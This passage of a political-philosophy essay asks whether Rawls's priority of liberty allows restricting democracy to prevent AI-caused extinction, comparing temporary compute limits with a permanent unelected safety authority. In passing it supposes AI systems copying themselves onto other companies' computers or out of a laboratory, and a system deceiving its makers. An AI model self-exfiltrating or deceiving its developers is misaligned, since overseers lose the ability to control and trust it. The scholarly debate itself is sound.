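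The power to vote a government out works well against a safety policy that is failing slowly, such as a pause that has dragged on while people die for lack of new medicines. After a sudden extinction there would be no voters, so elections could help only if accidents or other warnings came first and voters understood them. Porter and Gibbons similarly describe preventing existential catastrophes as wholly proactive. Elections protect better against permanent despotism, because citizens usually see some abuse of power before it becomes complete.

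Elections also affect what leaders spend money on. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. An elected leader who needs 50 million votes can offer each voter only $200. If the same money could fund a safety programme that each person values at $1,000, the voters would prefer the programme and the generals would prefer the cash. Goldstein and Salib use this theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, to argue that democratic leaders will keep providing public goods, which benefit everyone at once. Protection from extinction is one such good. But elected leaders gain support by providing it only if voters recognise its value, which Porter and Gibbons doubt, and the theory hardly covers legislators chosen by lot who cannot seek another term.

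Goldstein and Salib also use an invented example to compare liberal institutions with a small group of well-meaning people who seize power. The group has a 20% chance of success and would then achieve half of the best possible future, so its plan is worth 10% of the best future on average. Liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%. The example shows why a supporter of Option 3 has to count the chance that the authority goes wrong, but the result depends on liberal institutions being certain to succeed. If a liberal society had only a 20% chance of surviving, its average would fall to 9%, slightly less than the 10% from seizing power.

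They support their confidence with the example of Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but predicted the wrong result because he did not foresee that democracies would respond with reforms such as the welfare state. AI may turn out the same way, but a society could survive decades of bad factory conditions while it worked out what to do about them, and it might not have that time with AI.

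### Whether reform would be enough

If democracy's weaknesses come from the way it is organised, a society might correct them and keep equal votes. Porter and Gibbons consider six proposals:

| Proposal | Porter and Gibbons's objection |
|---|---|
| Constitutional protection for future generations | Voters would care more about the future but still be ignorant and irrational |
| An ombudsman for future generations | The same |
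| Reserved seats for young legislators | Young people are often ignorant too, and the quota violates equal political liberty |
| Extra weight for young people's votes | The same |
| A legislative chamber chosen by lot | Its powers would be mainly advisory, and a chamber that screened out the least informed might do better |
| A chamber that represents the young and future generations | The same |

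They think the two chambers would help most, since members could hear from experts and discuss the evidence at length. A constitution could easily meet their complaint about advisory powers by giving a chamber power to make law. Their other objection, that some better body is possible, applies to almost any institution and doesn't show that the improvement would justify excluding anyone from power.

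A chamber chosen by lot also makes the boundary of democracy less clear. Porter and Gibbons count a system that replaces elections with a lottery as non-democratic, because citizens do not vote. But everyone has the same chance of being chosen, so nobody has less political power than anyone else before the draw. The parties might regard this as another form of equal political liberty. They could not say the same of a system that gave graduates extra votes, or of the authority in Option 3.

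Goldstein and Salib agree that democracies will need new rules. If AI systems could vote, for example, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest capping AI systems' total share of the vote, or placing some decisions beyond ordinary legislation, as the US Bill of Rights does. They are warier of proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend perhaps centuries deciding what to do next. At 3% growth a year, an economy grows roughly 360-fold in 200 years, so they suspect that keeping society unchanged for that long would require illiberal restrictions. The limits in Option 2 would leave most of the economy free to grow.

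### A similar argument about climate change

In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), the political theorist Ross Mittiga takes up an existing debate over whether climate change could justify authoritarian power. Mittiga argues that a legitimate government must keep its citizens safe and use its power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means respecting rights and holding elections. Normally a government can do both. When it can't, Mittiga argues, safety comes first, because democracy cannot last long without it. This resembles Rawls's remark that meeting basic needs may take priority over liberty.

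On this view, governments facing a climate emergency might be justified in censoring climate denial, or in overturning referendums that reject carbon taxes. Mittiga suggests that such powers are justified only if no other option can deal with the emergency in time, the powers have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the emergency requires. He offers the argument as a warning that governments should act early, while measures that aren't authoritarian can still work.

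Lazar and Wallace object that a crisis is not the same as an emergency. Emergency powers are for urgent, sudden and temporary dangers that leave a government no time to pass a law. Climate change is urgent, but legislatures have had decades to act. People who want to bypass them believe that democracy *will not* solve the problem, not that it *cannot*. Lazar and Wallace call this "a refusal of democracy". Even in a real emergency, legislatures and courts review what the government has done, and voters can punish it later.

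Emergency powers have been compared to a loaded gun left on a table for anyone to pick up. In Germany's Weimar Republic, governments used emergency decrees so often that authoritarian rule came to seem normal, which made it easier for Hitler to take power in 1933. Cremer and Kemp have a similar fear about existential risk, because worse threats make extreme powers easier to justify. They note that the danger of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. This correlation does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it does not support the idea that they save lives.

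Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies that his critics misread him and that he agrees emergency powers are dangerous. He rejects authoritarian regimes and denies wanting to ban people with unorthodox climate views from office, although his earlier article listed disqualifying people with a history of climate denial among the steps a government might justifiably take. He still thinks climate change is an emergency. If astronomers found an asteroid that would probably hit the Earth at the end of the century, and only decades of work starting immediately could deflect it, most people would call it an emergency even though the danger would be neither sudden nor temporary.

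Mittiga seems right about the asteroid, but the example doesn't show that anyone should cancel elections. A legislature could pay for the work and renew the budget every year. Special powers would be necessary only if it refused or its procedures were too slow.

The two sides also disagree about how well each kind of government has handled climate change. Lazar and Wallace cite research that finds democracies, particularly those with little corruption, do more about it. Mittiga considers the evidence too limited to favour either, and notes that yearly global emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) also reports a notable gap in research on authoritarian governments. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) agree with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but do not think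 the type of regime is the main obstacle to better policy. Autocracies also differ in how they respond to climate change, which *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* attributes to the combination of their fossil fuel wealth and the limits on their rulers' power. If researchers cannot settle which kind of government does better on emissions, which they can measure every year, they are unlikely to settle it for the risk of extinction.

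Mittiga wants citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, with legal authority over climate policy. He thinks they would be more democratic than present governments, even if some people found their decisions authoritarian. His proposal is close to what Cremer and Kemp want for existential risk, and to one of the experiments Porter and Gibbons would permit. All of them could support an assembly with power over AI safety, though they might disagree about whether to call it democracy.

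Option 3 fails Mittiga's own tests if temporary limits would be enough, because the authority would then be unnecessary. Even if only the authority could prevent extinction, giving it permanent power goes beyond what an emergency that might end requires. Lazar and Wallace add that abolishing democracy in one country could not be necessary if the solution also depends on other countries. An authority that stopped AI research in the United States but not in China would take away Americans' votes and leave much of the danger in place.

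AI might still create emergencies that need a response before a legislature could meet. Engineers could discover, for example, that a system was copying itself to other companies' computers. *Why Eco-Authoritarianism Is Not the Solution* (2025), an interview with Lazar and Wallace in Review of Democracy, discusses how well-designed emergency legislation could be useful, and their article gives the example of wildfires in British Columbia. Provincial officials, municipalities and First Nations there agree beforehand on who will do what, and practise the plan, so that nobody has to choose between acting quickly and consulting the people affected. A legislature could prepare for dangerous AI in the same way. It might let a regulator shut down a data centre at once, require a judge to review the order within days, and have the power lapse after two years unless elected representatives renewed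 it.

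## Checking a restriction against the defences of the liberty priority

A law that lets a regulator shut down a data centre restricts what some people can do, but it does not necessarily violate Rawls's first principle. His writings suggest five questions for deciding whether a restriction is compatible with the priority of liberty. Their order matters because a law that does not limit a basic liberty does not have to meet the stricter conditions for limiting one.

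### 1. Does the measure restrict a basic liberty?

Rawls gave priority to a list of particular liberties, not to liberty in general. In his 1981 lecture, he explained that he kept the list short because each addition would create more conflicts between liberties and weaken the protection of the most essential ones. Other freedoms, such as the freedom to advertise a product, are protected only by a general presumption that governments should not interfere without a good reason.

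The law can also regulate a listed liberty without restricting it, as rules of order do in a debate. Rawls admitted that he had failed to draw this distinction at crucial points in *A Theory of Justice*. He later held that each basic liberty has a "central range of application", which citizens need to develop and use their two moral powers. Rules about time, place and procedure are acceptable as long as they leave that range intact.

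Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include a right to own a large computing cluster, because he thought people could develop their moral powers without a right to own the means of production. Freedom of inquiry is harder to classify, because he listed freedom of thought but was mainly concerned with political, religious and moral discussion, not technical research.

The table applies his distinction to some measures that a government might take against dangerous AI.

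| Measure | Freedom affected | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Capping the size of private computing clusters | Owning means of production | Not a basic liberty |
| Delaying the sale of a new AI system | Commerce | Not a basic liberty |
| Closing one field of AI research for three years | Choice of occupation | Regulation, if researchers can work in other fields |
| Forbidding publication of a dangerous training method | Freedom of thought | Disputed |
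| Forbidding people to argue for building superintelligence | Political speech | Restriction |
| Abolishing elections | Equal political liberty | Restriction |

In the disputed case, Rawls would give more weight to a claim to free speech if citizens need that kind of speech to judge whether their laws are just or to work out how to live. Product advertising does little for either purpose, so he would let the law punish false advertising and require warning labels. Detailed instructions for training a dangerous system may also do little for either. But a paper showing that a system deceives its makers would matter to anyone deciding how to vote on AI, and the same paper might contain those instructions.

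Option 1 restricts nothing. The limits on computing and training runs in Option 2 don't restrict a basic liberty, so a legislature can adopt them as it would any other safety law. If Option 2 also bans publishing results, the ban needs a stronger justification. Option 3 abolishes a basic liberty.

### 2. Is the evidence of a kind that everyone can accept?

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that a government may limit liberty of conscience only to protect public order and security, since everyone's liberty depends on these, and only if it can reasonably expect damage otherwise. It must rely on ordinary observation and uncontroversial scientific methods. The damage must be "reasonably certain or imminent", not just possible or, in some cases, even probable. If a government could act on a doctrine that only some citizens accept, it would privilege those citizens, and nobody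 in the original position would agree to that without knowing whose doctrine it would be.

Rawls contrasted two kinds of intolerance. Thomas Aquinas defended the execution of heretics by arguing that they deserve at least the same punishment as forgers, since forgers corrupt money, which sustains life on earth, while heretics corrupt faith, which is the life of the soul. Someone who does not share Aquinas's religion has no way to check the premise about faith. John Locke refused to tolerate atheists and Catholics because he believed, wrongly, that they could not be trusted to keep the bonds of civil society, but experience could show that this belief was wrong.

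Forecasts about AI are more like Locke's claim than Aquinas's. Tests can provide evidence for or against the prediction that advanced systems will escape human control. But much of the argument concerns systems that nobody has built, and Rawls would not limit a liberty because of plausible reasoning alone, without experience to support it. He rejected Rousseau's argument that people cannot live in peace with neighbours they believe to be damned, because in practice they often do.

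By this standard, the 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% does not justify restricting a liberty as important as conscience, because a 5% chance is far from reasonable certainty. Tests in which systems repeatedly copied themselves out of a laboratory would be much stronger evidence, because anyone with the necessary training could examine the records.

The requirement that harm be imminent is harder to apply to extinction, because by the time people were about to die it might be too late to save them. A defender of Rawls could instead ask whether the last chance to prevent the harm is imminent. Villagers below a dam, for example, have enough reason to leave once engineers can show everyone a crack. This test goes beyond what Rawls wrote, but it keeps his main requirement that the government's evidence must not depend on a doctrine some citizens reject.

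Ordinary laws don't have to meet this standard. Rawls expected people to disagree reasonably about social and economic policy, because such policy often depends on speculative theories. In such cases he thought it enough that a law was not clearly unjust and that a legislature had passed it under a just constitution. Legislators could therefore adopt Option 2's limits on hardware even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

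Rawls set a much stricter condition for suppressing political speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of several Communist Party leaders. It adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a court asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil' discounted by its improbability" justifies the invasion of free speech. Rawls objected that the formula treats free speech as one more item in a calculation of social benefits.

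When the possible harm is extinction, Hand's formula could permit bans on speech that adds very little risk. Suppose an article calling for faster AI development raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight deaths on average, and a court using the formula might ban the article. Rawls would allow a ban on political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when democratic institutions cannot work effectively and their procedures for emergencies cannot operate, so a grave danger alone would not justify one. He pointed out that the United States held elections during its Civil War, and he thought the country had never had such a crisis.

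Rawls also imagined a democracy debating whether to reduce its nuclear weapons while an autocratic rival kept its own. The decision might be very dangerous, and he thought this was why people had to be free to discuss it. By the same reasoning, people should be free to argue for building superintelligence quickly or for banning it.

Option 3 would also require a constitutional crisis, because it suspends democracy altogether. Its supporters would have to show that elected governments could not act against the danger, which is different from showing that the danger is great.

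### 3. Could the people who lose liberty keep to the agreement?

Rawls thought the test of the strains of commitment was especially important because the parties choose principles once and for all. Suppose a society may take away a minority's political rights whenever this makes the majority rich enough. Members of the minority would have to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that people who were already better off could gain more. Rawls doubted that anyone could promise this in good faith.

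He limited the argument in two ways that affect the choice about AI. It does not cover the sacrifices people make in an emergency, when some or all "must pitch in for the common good". And if every available principle carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. A supporter of Option 3 could argue that this is such a case, because nobody could promise in good faith to let a company risk killing their children either. But this works only if Option 2 is also too dangerous, because if temporary limits are enough, the parties have an agreement that people can keep.

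Self-respect gives the parties another reason to protect equal liberty. Rawls defined self-respect as a person's confidence that their plans are worth carrying out and that they can carry them out. Without it, he wrote, "nothing may seem worth doing". People's confidence depends partly on how others treat them, and a constitution that gives everyone the same basic liberties publicly recognises each person as a full member of society. Rawls added in *A Theory of Justice* that equal political rights make ordinary citizens feel more competent, because others expect them to have political opinions and to consider everyone's interests.

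Porter and Gibbons leave aside the argument from self-respect but answer the argument from strains of commitment. They say an agreement strains people too much only if it fails to protect their fundamental interest in developing their moral powers. A catastrophe would defeat that interest by killing them, so a political system that made catastrophe less likely would protect it better, even with unequal votes.

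Porter and Gibbons are right that survival is a fundamental interest. But Rawls tied the political liberties to the sense of justice, so someone who survives without a vote has lost an important way of using one of the two moral powers. The reply therefore succeeds only if people have to give up the vote to survive, but they claim only that some system without equal votes might reduce the risk further.

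Porter and Gibbons also deny that unequal political power would insult anyone. Rawls based equality on having the moral powers to the minimum degree needed to take part in society and follow fair rules. Porter and Gibbons argue that people can support unequal votes while accepting that every citizen meets this minimum. They need only believe that equal votes are not always the best way to deal with one complicated problem. Porter and Gibbons compare this to judicial review, in which only a few judges can strike down laws. Few people think this makes everyone else an inferior citizen.

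The comparison works better for some kinds of inequality than for others. A judge holds a special office but has one vote like everybody else. If a government gave extra votes to people who passed an examination, those who failed would learn that the state trusted their neighbours' judgement more than theirs. They might reasonably feel demeaned even if the law declared them equal in moral status. Option 3 avoids ranking neighbours in this way by excluding nearly everyone, but it also denies nearly everyone the public recognition that Rawls thought an equal vote provides.

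Option 2 creates much less strain. A researcher might lose three years of work on a promising system, which could be a serious disappointment. But they could still take another job, criticise the law in public and vote against the legislators who passed it.

### 4. Could a later stage deal with the danger?

In Rawls's four-stage sequence, the parties choose only the principles of justice and leave other problems to the better-informed people who write the constitution, pass the laws and apply them. People could introduce protections against AI at any of these later stages. A constitution might create an independent safety regulator, a legislature might limit the size of companies' training runs, and an official might order a particular company to stop. The parties would not have to give up equal political liberty to make these protections possible.

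Rawls also let delegates limit what a majority can do. He accepted devices that reduce voters' power, such as a bill of rights, a second legislative chamber and judicial review, if they made people's other liberties more secure and applied to everyone equally. He thought delegates should narrow majority rule until the danger of losing control over officials just balanced the security gained. For example, they might require 60% of legislators to agree before a limit on AI could end early, which would make a reckless repeal less likely and leave voters most of their control. Appointing regulators for life might protect them slightly better from political pressure, but voters would have much less control, and under Option 3 voters would have none.

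Porter and Gibbons reply that the two principles restrict the delegates' choice too much. Delegates can choose only among constitutions that guarantee equal political liberty, and there is no particular reason to expect the safest system to be one of these. Most existing democracies do almost nothing about existential risk, even though they have many different constitutions.

But a society doesn't need the safest possible system. People accept building codes that allow kitchens, even though banning them would prevent some fires, as long as the codes make fires rare enough. If a democratic constitution can reduce the danger from AI to an acceptable level, people have little reason to give up equal votes because some other system might reduce it further. The poor record of existing democracies is more worrying, though it is mostly the record of governments that have hardly tried to reduce the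 danger.

Porter and Gibbons also point out that Rawls left much of constitutional design open, and they think he could have done the same with the distribution of political power. But Rawls assumed that devices such as judicial review would limit everyone's political liberty equally. He thought unequal votes needed a further justification, addressed to the people who would have less power.

Porter and Gibbons argue that a defender of Rawls can't count on voters in a just society being better informed and more far-sighted than voters are now. On their reading, Rawls expected even the citizens of a just society to have limited knowledge and to judge badly at times because of anxiety, bias and preoccupation with their own affairs. This reading seems fair, so a democratic constitution has to make AI safe enough with ordinary voters.

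### 5. Would those with less liberty accept the loss, and could they get it back?

Some restrictions may still be necessary after a society has tried everything else. Under Rawls's rule for unequal liberty, the people with less liberty must find the arrangement acceptable because it makes their other liberties more secure.

Rawls's example was John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Mill thought this would benefit everyone, including people with only one vote, because wiser voters would tip close decisions towards justice. Rawls did not endorse the proposal, but he thought Mill had offered the right kind of argument. He compared the arrangement to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do.

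The members of a safety authority would also die in an extinction, so in that respect they resemble the captain. But unlike citizens, they would have an interest in keeping their power. They might exaggerate the danger to stay in office or ignore abuses that did not increase the risk of extinction. A captain's power over the passengers also ends when the ship reaches port, whereas nothing ends the authority's power.

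Porter and Gibbons say that their argument takes the form Rawls required, because people who gave up political equality would do so for the sake of their lives and other liberties. But Rawls put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the inequality, who would have to show that people with less power would be more secure. Doubts about whether democracy always minimises risk don't show this.

Citizens also could not meet the condition just by signing away their rights. Rawls held that the basic liberties are inalienable, so the law must not enforce an agreement to give one up, even one made freely. A person may promise to vote for a particular party, for example, but remains free to break the promise. Rawls cited Montesquieu's view that selling one's citizenship is so extravagant that we cannot suppose anyone would do it. So even if every citizen signed a contract that put the safety authority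 in charge, they could demand elections the following year.

Porter and Gibbons note that people with very different beliefs could unanimously accept principles of justice that did not require democracy. But this would be an agreement about which principles are fair, and Rawls's parties would still need good reasons to make it.

A restriction that applies equally to everyone is easier to justify. Rawls imagined rival religious sects collecting weapons for a civil war. The government bans the weapons and lets courts convict anyone found with them at home, unless the person can prove that someone else put them there. The law might punish a few innocent people, but citizens could accept it as the smaller threat to their freedom, provided the penalties were not too severe. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to hidden computing clusters. It might hold a warehouse owner responsible for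 thousands of unregistered chips found inside, and impose a fine instead of a prison sentence.

Citizens must also be able to expect their liberties to be restored, since Rawls let even poor societies withhold liberties only while working towards establishing them in full. Option 2 meets this requirement because its limits expire. Option 3 does not, because it sets no election date and gives citizens no lawful way to demand an election.

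### If nobody survives to use the liberties

The strongest objection to this approach is that a restriction could fail one of these tests and yet be the only way to prevent extinction. If the priority of liberty allowed no exceptions, it would forbid that restriction, and nobody would survive to exercise the liberties it protected.

One response is to weaken the priority, as Davenport (1996) does in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties* by proposing a "conditional priority" in place of Rawls's absolute one. He observes that someone can reject utilitarianism, and refuse to sacrifice individuals for the general good, without protecting liberties as much as Rawls did. But his version would not help a supporter of Option 3, because he complains that Rawls gave too little weight to the political liberties. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised public debate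 among citizens.

Another response is that extinction threatens the favourable conditions under which the priority applies. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls thought the United States had these conditions even though nuclear war already threatened it. A grave danger alone therefore cannot be enough to suspend the priority.

The best answer from Rawls's defenders is that the priority already allows restrictions when survival is at stake. A society may limit one liberty to save the rest, because Rawls gave priority to the basic liberties as a family rather than to any single one. He also believed that the parties would agree to a right of self-preservation. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that justice does not require people to "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence".

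On this view, the five questions make it harder for a government to take away liberty because of a false alarm, but they still allow a society to save itself. Rawls cited the case of Eugene Debs, the American socialist leader who was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech against the First World War. Rawls thought there was no crisis at the time that could justify suppressing political speech.

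Refusing every restriction would be as dangerous as accepting every one. Suppose that governments announce ten times in a century that only a loss of liberty can prevent extinction, and they are right once. Citizens who always refuse will avoid nine needless losses but die when the warning is true. Citizens who always agree will survive, but any of the nine needless losses could be permanent. Citizens who accept only restrictions that expire will survive and regain their liberties, as long as temporary restrictions are enough to prevent extinction.

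If elected governments could not stop a dangerous system, the defenders would have less to say. That might be the kind of constitutional crisis in which Rawls would allow a society to suspend democratic institutions, but only more or less temporarily, and only to preserve those institutions and the other basic liberties. Option 3 as it stands would not qualify, though an authority that could credibly promise to restore elections might.

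The hardest case is one in which only a permanent authority could keep people alive. Rawls's closest example is a group of city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and agree to enslave them instead. He thought this could be defensible as an improvement, since every citizen risked capture and slavery was less unjust than death. A supporter of Option 3 could say the same about losing the vote. But Rawls assumed that the prisoners' children would be free and that the cities would eventually exchange prisoners.
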